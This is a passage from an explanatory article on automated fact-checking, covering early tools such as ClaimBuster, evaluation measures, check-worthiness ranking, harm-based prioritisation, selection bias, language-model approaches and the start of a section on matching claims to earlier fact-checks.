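# Automated fact-checking as a tool for human fact-checkers: finding earlier fact-checks versus predicting whether a claim is true

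## What fact-checkers do, and why the first tools left most verdicts to them

Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of the work of testing whether public statements are true. Fact-checkers, most of them journalists, do this work by hand at organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain. A fact-checker takes a claim, meaning a statement about the world that evidence could support or contradict, and publishes an article on it, called a fact-check. The fact-check sets out the evidence and usually gives a verdict, either in a sentence or as a label. PolitiFact's labels run from "True" through "Half True" to "False", with "Pants on Fire" for the worst claims.

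Software can help in three main ways. It can pick out the claims worth checking from a speech or a day's news. It can search an archive of earlier fact-checks for one that deals with the same claim, which researchers call claim matching. Or it can predict the verdict. A group at the University of Texas at Arlington began building ClaimBuster, the most prominent of the early systems, in December 2014. The group made the most progress on picking out claims, also built a matcher, and left most verdicts to journalists.

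Speed was the main reason to want automated tools. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017), by ClaimBuster's developers, Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, estimated that a typical article takes about one day to research and write. It compared this with a 2009 finding that a meme, a phrase that people copy and pass on, typically takes 2.5 hours to move from the news media to blogs. The comparison is loose, since one figure measures labour and the other measures the lag between two kinds of outlet. Still, a claim can be well into its second or third audience before the article about it exists. *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, reported that practitioners have said a check does little to change the story if it misses the first few hours. More fact-checkers would help, and the number of active organisations grew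 from 44 in 2014 to almost 100 in 2016, but this increases the number of articles without reducing the time each one takes.

### The work, stage by stage

When George Osborne was Britain's finance minister, he claimed that real household disposable income was rising. The fact-checking blog of the broadcaster Channel 4 checked the claim, and Vlachos and Riedel (2014) used the result as an example in *Fact Checking*, the paper that defined fact-checking as a task for language software. The claim is ordinary and a good example to follow through the process.

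A fact-checker first has to notice the claim. In *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers* (2014), Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, and the computer scientist Jun Yang wrote that fact-checkers spent hours every day combing through articles, talk-show transcripts and campaign advertisements, and explained why they wanted a computer to do some of this work. Fact-checkers then have to decide whether a sentence contains a claim or only an opinion, whether anyone could verify it, whether the public would care, and whether someone trustworthy has already checked it. Researchers use the term check-worthiness for how far a sentence contains a factual claim whose truth matters to the public. Osborne's sentence is clearly check-worthy, while a factual sentence about what a minister had for lunch is not.

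Next, the fact-checker has to work out the right questions before looking for evidence, so Vlachos and Riedel split this stage in two. For Osborne's claim, a critical reader would ask what "real household disposable income" covers and what the calculation would show over other reasonable periods. The sources are mostly statistical tables and reports from governments and think tanks, though a fact-checker may also have to phone someone.

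The verdict on Osborne's claim depended on the period chosen. Income had grown in the second quarter of 2013, the latest on record, but had fallen by 0.1 per cent over the latest two quarters together. It was lower over the latest four quarters than over the previous four, but higher in 2012 as a whole than in 2011. Fact-checkers rated the claim half true.

The last step is to write up the research so that people will read it and believe it. In *The State of Automated Factchecking* (2016), Mevan Babakar and Will Moy of Full Fact called this a job for a human being. They thought it took perhaps more skill than the research, because the text has to simplify and people on opposing sides have to recognise it as fair. They also graded what software could do at every stage, from what was ready to use to what was still a research problem. The two ends of their scale looked like this in August 2016.

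| Stage | Ready to use | Furthest off |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Twitter, emails, websites, television subtitles | Radio and television through speech recognition |
| Spotting claims | Claims that someone has already fact-checked | The same claim in different words |
| Checking claims | Claims on one subject, in precise wording, with structured data to hand | Any claim, better than a person with the internet |
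| Writing and publishing | Simple text from templates | Persuasive text and tools for readers |

"Structured data" means figures in a form that a program can query, such as a database, as opposed to a paragraph in a report.

The checking row covers several different methods, which Babakar and Moy illustrated with the claim that Victoria and David Beckham are married. A program could look the couple up in the register of marriages. It could build a mathematical model of known facts and calculate whether the claim or its opposite is more probable. Or it could ignore the claim's meaning and track how the claim fares in open discussion, on the theory that true claims last longer there. Checking the register is the most reliable method but also the narrowest, because someone must first program the computer to look up marriages in a register.

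### How to tell whether a tool works

A few measures come up again and again in this field. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 sentences in a debate are worth checking. A program flags 40 sentences, and 30 of those are among the 50. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that are worth checking, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of sentences worth checking that it flagged, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a program that flagged nothing would classify 950 of the 1,000 sentences correctly.

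Many tools rank items and let the user choose the cut-off. Precision at k is the share of relevant items among the k ranked highest, so if 8 of the top 10 sentences are worth checking, precision at 10 is 0.8. The highest possible score depends on how many sentences in the text are worth checking. If there are only 5, precision at 10 cannot exceed 0.5.

A search through old fact-checks is usually judged by whether it finds the right one at all. Hit rate at k is the share of searches in which the right fact-check is among the first k results. If it is among the first five in 170 of 200 searches, the hit rate at 5 is 0.85, regardless of its position within those five.

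Verdict prediction needs something else, because some labels are far more common than others. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) for one label into a single score:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Macro F1 averages the F1 score over all the labels with equal weight. Suppose 90 claims in a test are false and 10 are true, and a model labels every claim "false". It is right 90% of the time. For the label "false", its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. For "true", its F1 is 0. Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.47, which is low because the model never identifies a true claim.

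Precision and recall trade off against each other, and fact-checkers favoured precision. Babakar and Moy argued that a tool that accurately checks 10% of claims is pure gain, while one that checks 20% and gets half of them wrong creates work. Both tools get the same number of claims right, but someone has to go through everything the second produces to find its errors.

### Prototypes that stayed prototypes

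Adair (2021), in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*, recalled that soon after he started PolitiFact in 2007, readers began asking for fact-checks to pop up on live television. The technology of the time could not do this, so he made a PowerPoint slide showing how it might look.

Dan Schultz, then a master's student at the MIT Media Lab, came closer with Truth Goggles, which he built between 2010 and 2012. While someone read an article, the program was supposed to search the text for paraphrases of claims that fact-checkers had already checked, and show the reader the fact-check. The matching never worked well. In Schultz's pilot study, the interface changed people's beliefs, but he had to pair the claims with the fact-checks by hand.

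The *Washington Post* tried the same thing with video. Its Truth Teller program transcribed a politician's speech, extracted the claims, compared them with a database of fact-checks from the *Post*, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, and showed the verdict as the video played. The paper had asked the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, for $700,000 and received $50,000. It finished a prototype in January 2013, after three months of work, and released a public beta that September. According to Tamar Wilner's 2016 account for Poynter, a journalism institute, the staff had to keep updating the program to recognize new phrasings of the same falsehood, and reporters and editors had to make up for its transcription errors. The *Post* never announced an end to the project, but by 2016 a spokeswoman was calling it an experiment that had received no resources for a couple of years.

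LazyTruth, a browser extension that searched emails for phrases from well-known chain letters, closed in 2013, the year it opened. In 2016, Babakar and Moy listed more than a dozen projects and found none that fact-checkers or journalists used widely.

Truth Goggles, Truth Teller and LazyTruth all reused verdicts that people had already reached, so their problems don't show that machines cannot judge truth. They had trouble with transcription, with paraphrase (Hassan and colleagues noted that Truth Teller compared strings of text and not their meaning), and with archives too small to contain most of what a politician might say. Money was also a problem. Craig Silverman, who had run a rumour-tracking site, told the ClaimBuster team in 2015 that newsrooms were probably not their customers. As he pointed out in First Draft, an editor who gets a list of claims from such a tool still has to find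 journalists to work on them. The better market might be companies that wanted to know what people were saying about them.

One project of those years, iCheck, did test claims itself. Adair and Yang's team showed it in 2014, using congressional votes and baseball statistics. Given the claim that a senator votes with the party 90% of the time, a fact-checker would ask over what period, and whether other senators, perhaps even some from the opposing party, score nearly as high. iCheck varied the terms of the claim in a great many ways and calculated how the conclusion changed, so it could expose a claim that was technically correct but gave a partial view. The method would have suited Osborne's claim. But it required someone to have already put the votes, home runs or household incomes into a database, and the team described its aim as freeing people from drudgery, not replacing them.

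### How ClaimBuster was put together

ClaimBuster's developers planned for the whole job. Their 2017 paper describes five components, in the order in which a sentence would pass through them.

The claim monitor gathers text. For the 2016 American presidential debates, it used a decoding device to extract the closed captions from the television signal. It also followed 2,220 Twitter accounts of politicians and news organisations, and the transcripts of the Australian parliament. The claim spotter scores each sentence by how likely it is to contain an important factual claim. The claim matcher then searches for the high-scoring sentences in a repository of fact-checks from sites such as PolitiFact and CNN. If it finds a match, the system sends the earlier fact-check directly to the user.

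If it found none, the claim went to the claim checker, which turned it into a question for Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers factual questions from its own structured data, and for Google's answer boxes, the short direct answers that appear above some search results. For example, "Lesotho has a population of 2 million" would become a question about the population of Lesotho. If the answer clearly disagreed with the claim, the program could derive a verdict. At the same time, it ran an ordinary Google search for the claim, downloaded the top pages, and extracted sentences that resembled the claim, along with a few sentences around each. The fact-check reporter then compiled the verdict, if there was one, and the evidence, and published them on the project's website. The system also posted high-scoring claims on Twitter, about 13,000 by the time of the paper.

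ClaimBuster's builders hoped to automate the verdict eventually, so the common summary that they chose to leave it to people is not quite right. In a 2015 paper, *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking*, Hassan, Adair and five co-authors called full automation the "Holy Grail", meaning a system that would be fully automatic, instant, accurate and accountable, according to Alexios Mantzarlis, who covered the paper for Poynter (2015). They expected it to take many years. Two years later, Hassan and colleagues wrote that ClaimBuster already gave true-or-false verdicts on certain types of claim, and that when complete it could become the first end-to-end system. In *New Tech & Check projects will provide pop-up fact-checking*, the Duke Reporters' Lab announced $1.2 million in grants towards the same goal.

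Fact-checkers were also open to automating verdicts. In 2016, Full Fact planned to have a system in use within a year that would check statistical claims and put verdicts on live television subtitles without human intervention.

The checker's results were modest. In 2018, Lucas Graves, a scholar of fact-checking, interviewed researchers and practitioners for the Reuters Institute in Oxford. He reported in *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking* that the Wolfram Alpha module was still at an early stage and could test only a tiny fraction of statements from real political debate. The checker therefore left most verdicts to journalists, though not all of them, and not as a matter of principle.

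The developers started with other parts of fact-checking because those were easier to automate. Mantzarlis reported that Moy had ranked the kinds of automation by difficulty. Recognising a claim that someone has already checked was the easiest, followed by spotting new claims, then testing claims of a fixed form against a particular database. Checking any claim on any subject was by far the hardest.

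### Why the verdict was the hard part

The problem raised most often was data. Chengkai Li, who led the work on ClaimBuster, told Graves that two challenges were putting a question to a source and "the lack of authoritative and comprehensive data". Full Fact had shown a basic program for checking statistics in 2013 and spent the following years on what it would need: an index of which source covers which topic, the statistics in open formats, and their caveats in a form software can read. Babakar and Moy said that at least as much effort had gone into working on the publishers of statistics as into development. Graves added that access to data tends to be worst in authoritarian countries with few independent media, where fact-checking is needed most.

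Even good data can lead a program to the wrong verdict if it lacks context. Babakar gave Graves the example of Britain's recorded murder rate, which jumps in 2003 because the authorities entered a serial killer's victims in that year's figures. Quoting the figure accurately would suggest a crime wave that did not happen. Claims also depend on who makes them and when. Vlachos and Riedel pointed out that a checker has to know a speaker is a British politician to know which country's figures to fetch, and most comparisons implicitly refer to the date they were made. Small changes in wording matter as well. Full Fact judged different phrasings of the claim that Britain would save £350 million a week by leaving the European Union "inaccurate to different degrees".

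Some of the evidence fact-checkers used was not online. When Vlachos and Riedel built the first public dataset for the task from the work of Channel 4 and PolitiFact, they found that some verdicts rested on personal communications, in which someone had answered a fact-checker's question. They excluded these, along with claims about cause and effect, claims about the future, and statements that were not about facts, such as whether a politician supports a policy. This left 106 of 221 fact-checked statements. The exact share means little, because it reflects two researchers' judgements on recent items from two websites. But they excluded more than half of the statements even though they had every reason to want a large dataset.

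Reasonable people also differ on some verdicts, such as the one on Osborne's claim. Another claim that Vlachos and Riedel excluded was that New Labour had promised "social improvement" and delivered a collapse in "social mobility". They left it out because neither term has an agreed definition, although Channel 4 had checked it. Graves, who had written a book on American fact-checkers, called deciding the truth of public claims difficult and often controversial work, and saw no reason why it should be less so for software.

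Last, somebody has to be accountable for the verdict. Vlachos and Riedel thought that users would trust a program's verdict only if it came with an analysis like the one a journalist writes. The 2015 paper used "accountable" in much the same sense, to describe a system that documents its steps so that outsiders can examine them. Babakar and Moy complained that machine-learning methods did not always offer reasoning a reader could judge. Schultz told Wilner that a wrong automatic "True" misleads the people who trusted the tool and leaves them less informed than before. These sources mostly treat accountability as a matter of showing the work. They only imply that a named person or newsroom should answer for a verdict and correct it, though fact-checking organisations already operated that way.

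Much of this difficulty came from the limits of software at the time. In 2018 Andreas Vlachos told Graves that programs could handle a claim that names a thing, a property and a number, but had trouble with "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa" because it relates several things at once. No team reached the 80% accuracy target in the Fast & Furious Fact Check Challenge, a public contest for instant fact-checking, according to its host, HeroX. Transcription, paraphrase and turning claims into questions were also problems that better programs could overcome. Vlachos did not expect to be able to automate what PolitiFact and Full Fact did for at least the next 5 or 10 years.

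Missing data is a different obstacle. A better program can read a table in a report that nobody has turned into a database, so part of Li's bottleneck was technical after all. But it won't help if a government never published the figure, or if only an official knows the answer, although in that case the program could perhaps write to the official and ask.

A smaller number of objections are matters of principle and would apply even to a perfect program. One is that computing can't settle whether "rising" should be judged by the latest quarter or the latest year. A program could list all the readings, as iCheck did for voting records, and would probably do so more thoroughly than a journalist on deadline, but choosing one label to cover them all is an editorial decision. Journalists have no special access to the right answer either, so this objection applies as much to one-word verdicts as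 to machines. Responsibility is the harder objection to overcome, because it concerns who publishes a verdict and is accountable for it, regardless of who or what reached it.

Matching a claim to an earlier fact-check avoided much of this. Graves observed that this approach relied on the difficult judgement fact-checkers had already made, and used software to retrieve their work when someone repeated the claim.

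## Ranking sentences by whether they are worth checking

Fact-checkers have to notice a claim before they can search an archive for it. The transcripts of the 21 American primary debates before the 2016 election averaged nearly 1,500 sentences each, and debates are a small part of what a fact-checker might read. Full Fact (2025) listed dozens of interviews with politicians every day, hours of footage from Parliament and thousands of news articles, of which its team can go through only a tiny fraction. ClaimBuster's scores let a journalist start with the sentences most likely to be worth checking and stop when time runs out.

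### How ClaimBuster scores a sentence

Hassan and colleagues sorted debate sentences into three classes. "But I think it's time to talk about the future" is non-factual, since it contains nothing to check. "Next Tuesday is Election day" is factual but unimportant. "Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive" is check-worthy, because the public would want to know whether it is true.

To train the model, the team collected the transcripts of the general-election presidential debates from 1960 to 2012 and kept the 20,788 sentences of at least five words that candidates had spoken. It then paid 374 people, mostly students, professors and journalists, to label the sentences. About one sentence in ten was a hidden test whose label three experts had already agreed on. People gained 0.2 points for a correct answer and lost 2.5 for confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy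 one. Only 86 people finished with a good enough record. A label became final when at least two of these 86 had chosen it and they formed a majority. After about 20 months, nearly every sentence had a label. Of these, 66% were non-factual, 10% unimportant and 24% check-worthy. A later release of the data, *ClaimBuster* (2020), includes the 2016 debates and has 23,533 sentences.

The program then turns each sentence into a list of numbers called features. Some features record which words the sentence contains, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Others count parts of speech, such as past-tense verbs, and types of entity, such as people. The developers' example is a sentence about President Bush coming into office when "the national debt was a little over five trillion". It has three past-tense verbs ("came", "had" and "was"), two number words ("five" and "trillion") and one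 person.

Past-tense verbs were the most useful single feature, and numbers were second. A past-tense verb usually reports something that has already happened, so there may be a record of it, while much of a debate consists of promises and appeals. In the labelled data, 45% of check-worthy sentences contained a number, against 6% of non-factual ones. With the same mix of labels, 1,000 sentences would include about 235 check-worthy ones, 106 of them with a number, and 663 non-factual ones, 40 of them with a number. Leaving out the unimportant factual sentences, about 73% of sentences with a number are check-worthy, compared with 26% of all the remaining sentences. Hassan and colleagues measured the usefulness of features with a random forest but ranked sentences with a different kind of model, so the order of features may not carry over exactly.

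The ranking itself comes from a support vector machine. This method treats every sentence as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, and looks for the boundary that best separates the check-worthy sentences from the other two classes. A standard formula then converts a sentence's position relative to the boundary into a probability:

score(x) = P(check-worthy | x)

The score is the estimated probability that sentence x is check-worthy, given its features. It does not estimate whether the sentence is true.

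### Debates, newsrooms and tweets

Hassan and colleagues tested the model on an early batch of 8,231 labelled sentences. In each of four rounds, they trained it on three quarters of the sentences and tested it on the rest. It reached 72% precision and 67% recall on check-worthy sentences, but it recognised only 24% of the unimportant factual ones, so telling a trivial fact from an important one was harder for it than telling fact from opinion.

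Precision was much higher at the top of the ranking than one would expect from those figures. It was 0.943 among the top 100 sentences according to the results table (the paper's text has 0.96), and 0.679 among the top 500. An off-the-shelf program for separating subjective from objective sentences could not have done the same job, because it classed 574 of 731 non-factual sentences as objective.

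The team also compared the scores with what newsrooms chose to check in the 2016 primary debates. The sentences CNN checked had an average score of 0.433, against 0.258 for the rest, and the gap for PolitiFact was almost identical. Hassan and colleagues took this to show that the tool was useful for finding important claims. But even a program that could only tell fact from opinion would produce a gap, because most debate sentences contain no factual claim and no newsroom would check them. A harder test would have compared the claims CNN checked with the factual claims it passed over.

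It is also hard to tell from the averages what a journalist would see. Candidates spoke 1,260 sentences that scored above 0.5, while the sentences CNN checked scored below 0.5 on average. The topics of the high-scoring sentences and the fact-checks mostly matched, and the economy made up about half of each. But social issues made up about 9% of the fact-checks and only 2% of the high-scoring sentences, perhaps because people argue about them with fewer figures.

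Agreement with CNN is an odd standard. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) warned that fact-checkers leave many check-worthy claims unchecked for lack of resources, so what they checked is not a reliable guide to what deserves checking. The comparison also involved no journalists working with the scores, so it could not show that the scores save time or lead to better choices.

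Tweets were a harder test for a model trained on debates. The team labelled 1,000 random tweets about politics, 39 of them as check-worthy, and had the model rank all 1,000. The table is calculated from the precision figures they reported.

| Tweets read, from the top | Check-worthy tweets found | Expected from reading at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 15 | 2 |
| 100 | 19 | 4 |
| 200 | 29 | 8 |
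| 500 | 35 | 20 |

Precision at 100 was 0.19, far below 0.943, but much of the difference comes from how rare check-worthy tweets are. There were only 39 to find, so even a perfect ranking would have scored 0.39. Someone who reads the top 100 of the 1,000 tweets finds 19 of the 39, where reading 100 at random would find about 4. The ranking is therefore useful to a newsroom that was never going to read all 1,000, but much less useful to one that must not miss any, because the other 20 check-worthy tweets are further down the list and four of them are in the bottom half.

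### Who decides what is important

In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, a collaboration between the charity Full Fact and two universities, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) argued that a claim's importance is heavily subjective and best left to fact-checkers rather than a program. Importance also changes over time. Claims about the European Union became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum, and a model trained on earlier judgements would not have reflected that. They also pointed out that ClaimBuster's labels came from people selected for agreeing with its developers. This makes the labels consistent, but people who disagreed about what the public cares about may have had a point.

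"Toward Automated Factchecking" describes a program that looks only for claims that someone could check. Full Fact's fact-checkers helped develop a scheme of seven sentence types to define these claims, and 80 volunteers applied it to sentences from British political television.

| Type | Example | Share of sentences | Counts as a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools" | 9.9% | Yes |
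| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" | 2.6% | Yes |
| Current laws or rules | How many children one adult may look after | 1.9% | Yes |
| Prediction | School funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019 | 4.4% | Yes |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit" | 3.0% | No |
| Other type of claim | "The party promised free childcare" | 23% | No |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 54.8% | No |

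The volunteers also found this difficult. Their agreement on the seven types was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the types were reduced to claim or no claim, as in the last column, agreement was 0.53. Counting only quantities as claims would have raised it to 0.70, but fact-checkers did not want to miss the other kinds of claim.

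Leaving out the sentences in the "other" row also reintroduced a judgement about importance. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues excluded them partly because the volunteers disagreed about them, and partly because Full Fact writes less often about voting records, quotations and opinion polls. The second reason reflects Full Fact's editorial priorities, and an organisation that follows voting records closely would exclude different sentences.

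The program represents each sentence by an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.79 for ClaimBuster's method rebuilt and trained on the same data, and most of the gain was in recall. Embeddings therefore worked better than counts of words and parts of speech. Since both programs were doing Full Fact's task, the comparison doesn't test whether detecting types is more useful than ranking by importance.

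Full Fact was right that a sentence's importance depends on things outside the sentence. But about one sentence in six from the television programmes was a claim under the chosen definition, and because that definition leaves out importance, the program doesn't rank the claims. A journalist who is short of time will probably read them in the order of broadcast, which has even less to do with importance than ClaimBuster's score does.

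### Ranking by likely harm

When fact-checkers explain their choices, they often talk about what could happen if people believed the claim. For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2023), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 fact-checkers from 15 countries, all of whom gave priority to falsehoods that could lead to physical harm, such as through violence or vaccine refusal. Few had a fixed procedure. According to a data scientist quoted in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), the team at Full Fact discusses the candidates each morning and asks how harmful each could be. The data scientist's example of a claim at the most harmful end was advice to inject bleach against coronavirus.

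Sehat and colleagues turned what they heard into a questionnaire called FABLE. Its questions cover how far a message divides society (fragmentation) and gives people something to act on (actionability), how easy it is to believe (believability), how likely it is to spread, and how far it takes advantage of vulnerable people (exploitativeness).

A sentence's wording gives fact-checkers very little indication of whether it is worth checking. One fact-checker described a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in an anti-vaccination T-shirt, which is a harmless joke on its own but not as part of a stream of similar messages. The importance of a claim also depends on where it spreads. Vaccine hesitancy was a long-standing problem in the United States, while an Indian fact-checker said that people there wanted the vaccine and could not get enough of it. In India, a simple rumour about child kidnapping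 had led to several deaths, but ClaimBuster would give that rumour the same score in both countries.

Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, has gone furthest in making harm something people can assess step by step. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact checking what matters*, sets out three questions, drawn from a study of 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading:

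1. Would the claim, if believed, leave people with a substantially false understanding?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question?
3. Do those people have the means and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeated?

The number of people who must believe a claim before it causes harm varies widely. A single believer carried out an armed attack on a Washington pizzeria that conspiracy theorists had linked to child abuse, whereas a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands of believers.

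Using this to choose claims is difficult because nobody knows whether a claim is false until someone has checked it. In a six-month trial in 2024, Africa Check, Full Fact and the news agency AFP dealt with the problem by using two questionnaires. The first had seven questions and was used to choose claims, so it asked what harm a claim might do if it were false. The second had 14 questions and followed the fact-check. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, a 2025 report from the University of Westminster's media research institute, quotes an independent study of the trial. The study found that the shorter questionnaire helped fact-checkers to drop low-risk claims quickly and to see dangers they had missed, but that applying the model consistently across people and organisations was a challenge.

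Ranking claims by potential harm is still open to the objection that importance is subjective, but it splits one vague judgement into several smaller ones that colleagues can debate. We don't yet know how accurate the forecasts of harm are, and Cunliffe-Jones lists an independent comparison of predicted and actual harms among the work still to be done. Software could already help with part of the assessment, for example by measuring how fast a claim is spreading or how often people repeat it.

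### Whose claims get checked

A single list of "check-worthy" sentences hides how much newsrooms disagree about what to check. Chloe Lim compared 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact with 325 by the *Washington Post* and found only 77 statements in common. A program that imitated PolitiFact perfectly would have picked out fewer than a quarter of the *Post*'s choices. Two newsrooms with far too much to check could overlap this little by chance, so the small overlap is not in itself evidence of bias.

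Some fact-checkers deliberately select claims unevenly. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) notes that FactCheck.org does not mark claims that turn out to be well supported, so true claims are missing from any dataset that relies on its articles. PolitiFact says it tries to balance its coverage of Democrats and Republicans, but it also says it concentrates on the party in power and on people who tend to make misleading statements.

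The most sensitive question is whether a politician's party affects which statements get checked. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counted 13,693 checked statements by American politicians, 8,053 from Republicans and 5,640 from Democrats. It also found that the false statements were more likely than the true ones to mention Democrats. Biased selection could produce these figures, but so could real differences in what politicians say. Separating the two would require a list of everything the fact-checkers could have checked, and no such list exists.

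A program can inherit these patterns if it learns from published fact-checks. ClaimRank, a rival of ClaimBuster, was trained to predict which debate claims nine organisations would pick out. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues pointed out that only three of the nine had signed the international code that commits fact-checkers to neutral and transparent selection. Full Fact chose not to give its program the speaker's identity, to stay impartial.

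A speaker's style can affect how a sentence is scored even when the speaker's name is hidden. ClaimBuster's developers had people label the sentences directly, which avoids copying newsroom habits, but the system's features favour people who cite figures. In the 2016 primaries, Donald Trump had fewer sentences with scores above 0.5 than Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders or Ted Cruz. That may be fair if he made fewer factual claims. But a vague falsehood can do as much damage as a precise one, and a journalist working down the list would reach it later.

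The labels also depend on whose interest the labellers have in mind. *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023) cites work on tweets about COVID-19 in which check-worthiness varied substantially with the wording of the question, for instance whether it asked about society at large or about vulnerable communities. ClaimBuster's definition refers to "the general public", so it can easily leave out a claim that matters a great deal to a few people.

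### From word counts to language models

ClaimBuster's first model made almost no use of word order. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, interpret each word using the words around it. Developers train them on huge amounts of ordinary text and can then fine-tune them by training them further on labelled examples of one task. Kartal, Kutlu and Guvenen (2020), in *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check*, built a ranker on an early transformer called BERT. It beat all earlier systems on the 2018 and 2019 data from CheckThat!, an annual competition in which research teams test their systems on the same material. ClaimBuster has since switched to a transformer too. Meng, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims*, trained it on slightly distorted versions of its input so that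 small changes would be less likely to cause errors.

CheckThat! included a check-worthiness task every year from 2018 to 2024. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best of that year's 26 English entries reached an F1 of 0.802 on check-worthy sentences from presidential debates. The winning team had fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model. ClaimBuster's original precision and recall give an F1 of about 0.70, on different sentences. The best Dutch score was 0.732 and the best Arabic score was 0.569. The Arabic test consisted of tweets about the war in Gaza, which began after the organisers had collected the training data, so the low score may be another case of a change in which topics are important.

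The competition has also dropped this task for 2026. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, describe three others: finding the scientific paper behind a social media post, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing whole fact-checking articles. They still list check-worthiness as the first step in fact-checking and say that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance, so its absence does not mean that the problem is solved.

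Users can give a large language model written instructions, called a prompt, instead of fine-tuning it. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models consistently beat prompted ones in CheckThat! *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a much larger collection of 123,722 texts in 16 languages. Two small fine-tuned transformers were correct about 92% of the time, compared with 79% for the best of 15 prompted models.

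The way the collection was built probably exaggerates the gap between fine-tuned and prompted models. The formal check-worthy texts came from fact-checking articles, but the source datasets had no formal texts labelled as not check-worthy, so those came from Wikipedia. A fine-tuned model can do well on the formal texts by learning to recognise Wikipedia's style, while a prompted model has no training on the collection from which to learn this. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, at about 97% on formal texts and 87% to 88% on informal ones. The informal texts have a milder version of the same problem, since in 11 of the 16 languages the ones labelled not check-worthy were machine translations from English. The prompted models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the newest.

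Newer models reversed this result, with prompted models scoring higher than a fine-tuned one. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 a list of criteria and six examples, and tested them on ClaimBuster's sentences from the 2016 debates. GPT-5.2 scored an F1 of 0.685 on the check-worthy class and Claude scored 0.631, while a fine-tuned model that a fact-checking start-up uses scored 0.505.

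GPT-5.2's score of 0.685 is close to the 0.70 that ClaimBuster reached in 2017 by counting words and parts of speech. The two tests used different debates, and ClaimBuster had the advantage of training on thousands of sentences with labels from the same project. GPT-5.2 is much better at understanding English, but that didn't help much because it lacked information about which sentences these particular labellers considered worth checking.

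Amatya and colleagues supplied some of that knowledge with a simple correction. For each new sentence, their program finds the k most similar sentences that people have already labelled, works out how far the model's scores for those were off, and adds the average error to the new score:

corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the k similar sentences

People label a sentence 1 if it is check-worthy and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model scores a sentence 0.8. It gave three similar sentences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but people labelled all three 0. The average error (label minus score) is −0.8, and adding it to the new sentence's score gives 0. With ten similar sentences, this correction raised Claude's F1 from 0.631 to about 0.72. It helped small models more. Before correction, one of them, Gemma 3 4B, flagged 66% of the debate sentences, while the labellers flagged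 26%.

This answers part of Full Fact's objection in practice, because an organisation that changes its mind about what matters can replace the labelled examples and keep the model. But the correction can only be as good as the labels. ClaimBuster's labellers marked "Iran now and Russia are now against us" as worth checking and "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state" as not worth checking, and a reasonable editor could disagree with both decisions. Similar wording can also mislead the correction. The labellers marked "I have no loans from Russia" as worth checking, but the correction lowered Gemma's score for it from 0.30 to −0.33.

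## Matching a new claim to an earlier fact-check

Similar wording causes even more trouble when a program searches an archive for an earlier fact-check of the same claim. The program should not match "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" with the nearly identical "Emmanuel Macron stated that inflation fell to 2%", because a fact-check of one doesn't help check the other. It should match "Hillary wants to give amnesty" with "Hillary Clinton wants to have open borders", although the wording is quite different. When the first of these claims came up in a 2016 presidential debate, PolitiFact pointed readers to its article on the second.

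### When two sentences make the same claim

The inflation example comes from Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021), which defines a match by truth conditions. A claim's truth condition is what the world would have to be like for the claim to be true. Two claims match if no possible situation makes one true and the other false. If t(c) stands for the truth condition of a claim c, then a new claim u matches a checked claim v when:

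t(u) = t(v)

Johnson could have made his statement without Macron making his, so the two claims don't match. Claims about different dates don't match either, even if neither sentence mentions a date. "Inflation is 2.5%" was true in Britain in only five months of the ten years before Full Fact's article, so a fact-check from one month may be wrong about the same sentence in the next. A claim may also leave out the place. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18". The original was in Bengali, which suggests Bangladesh, but a program that reads only the English translation doesn't have that clue.

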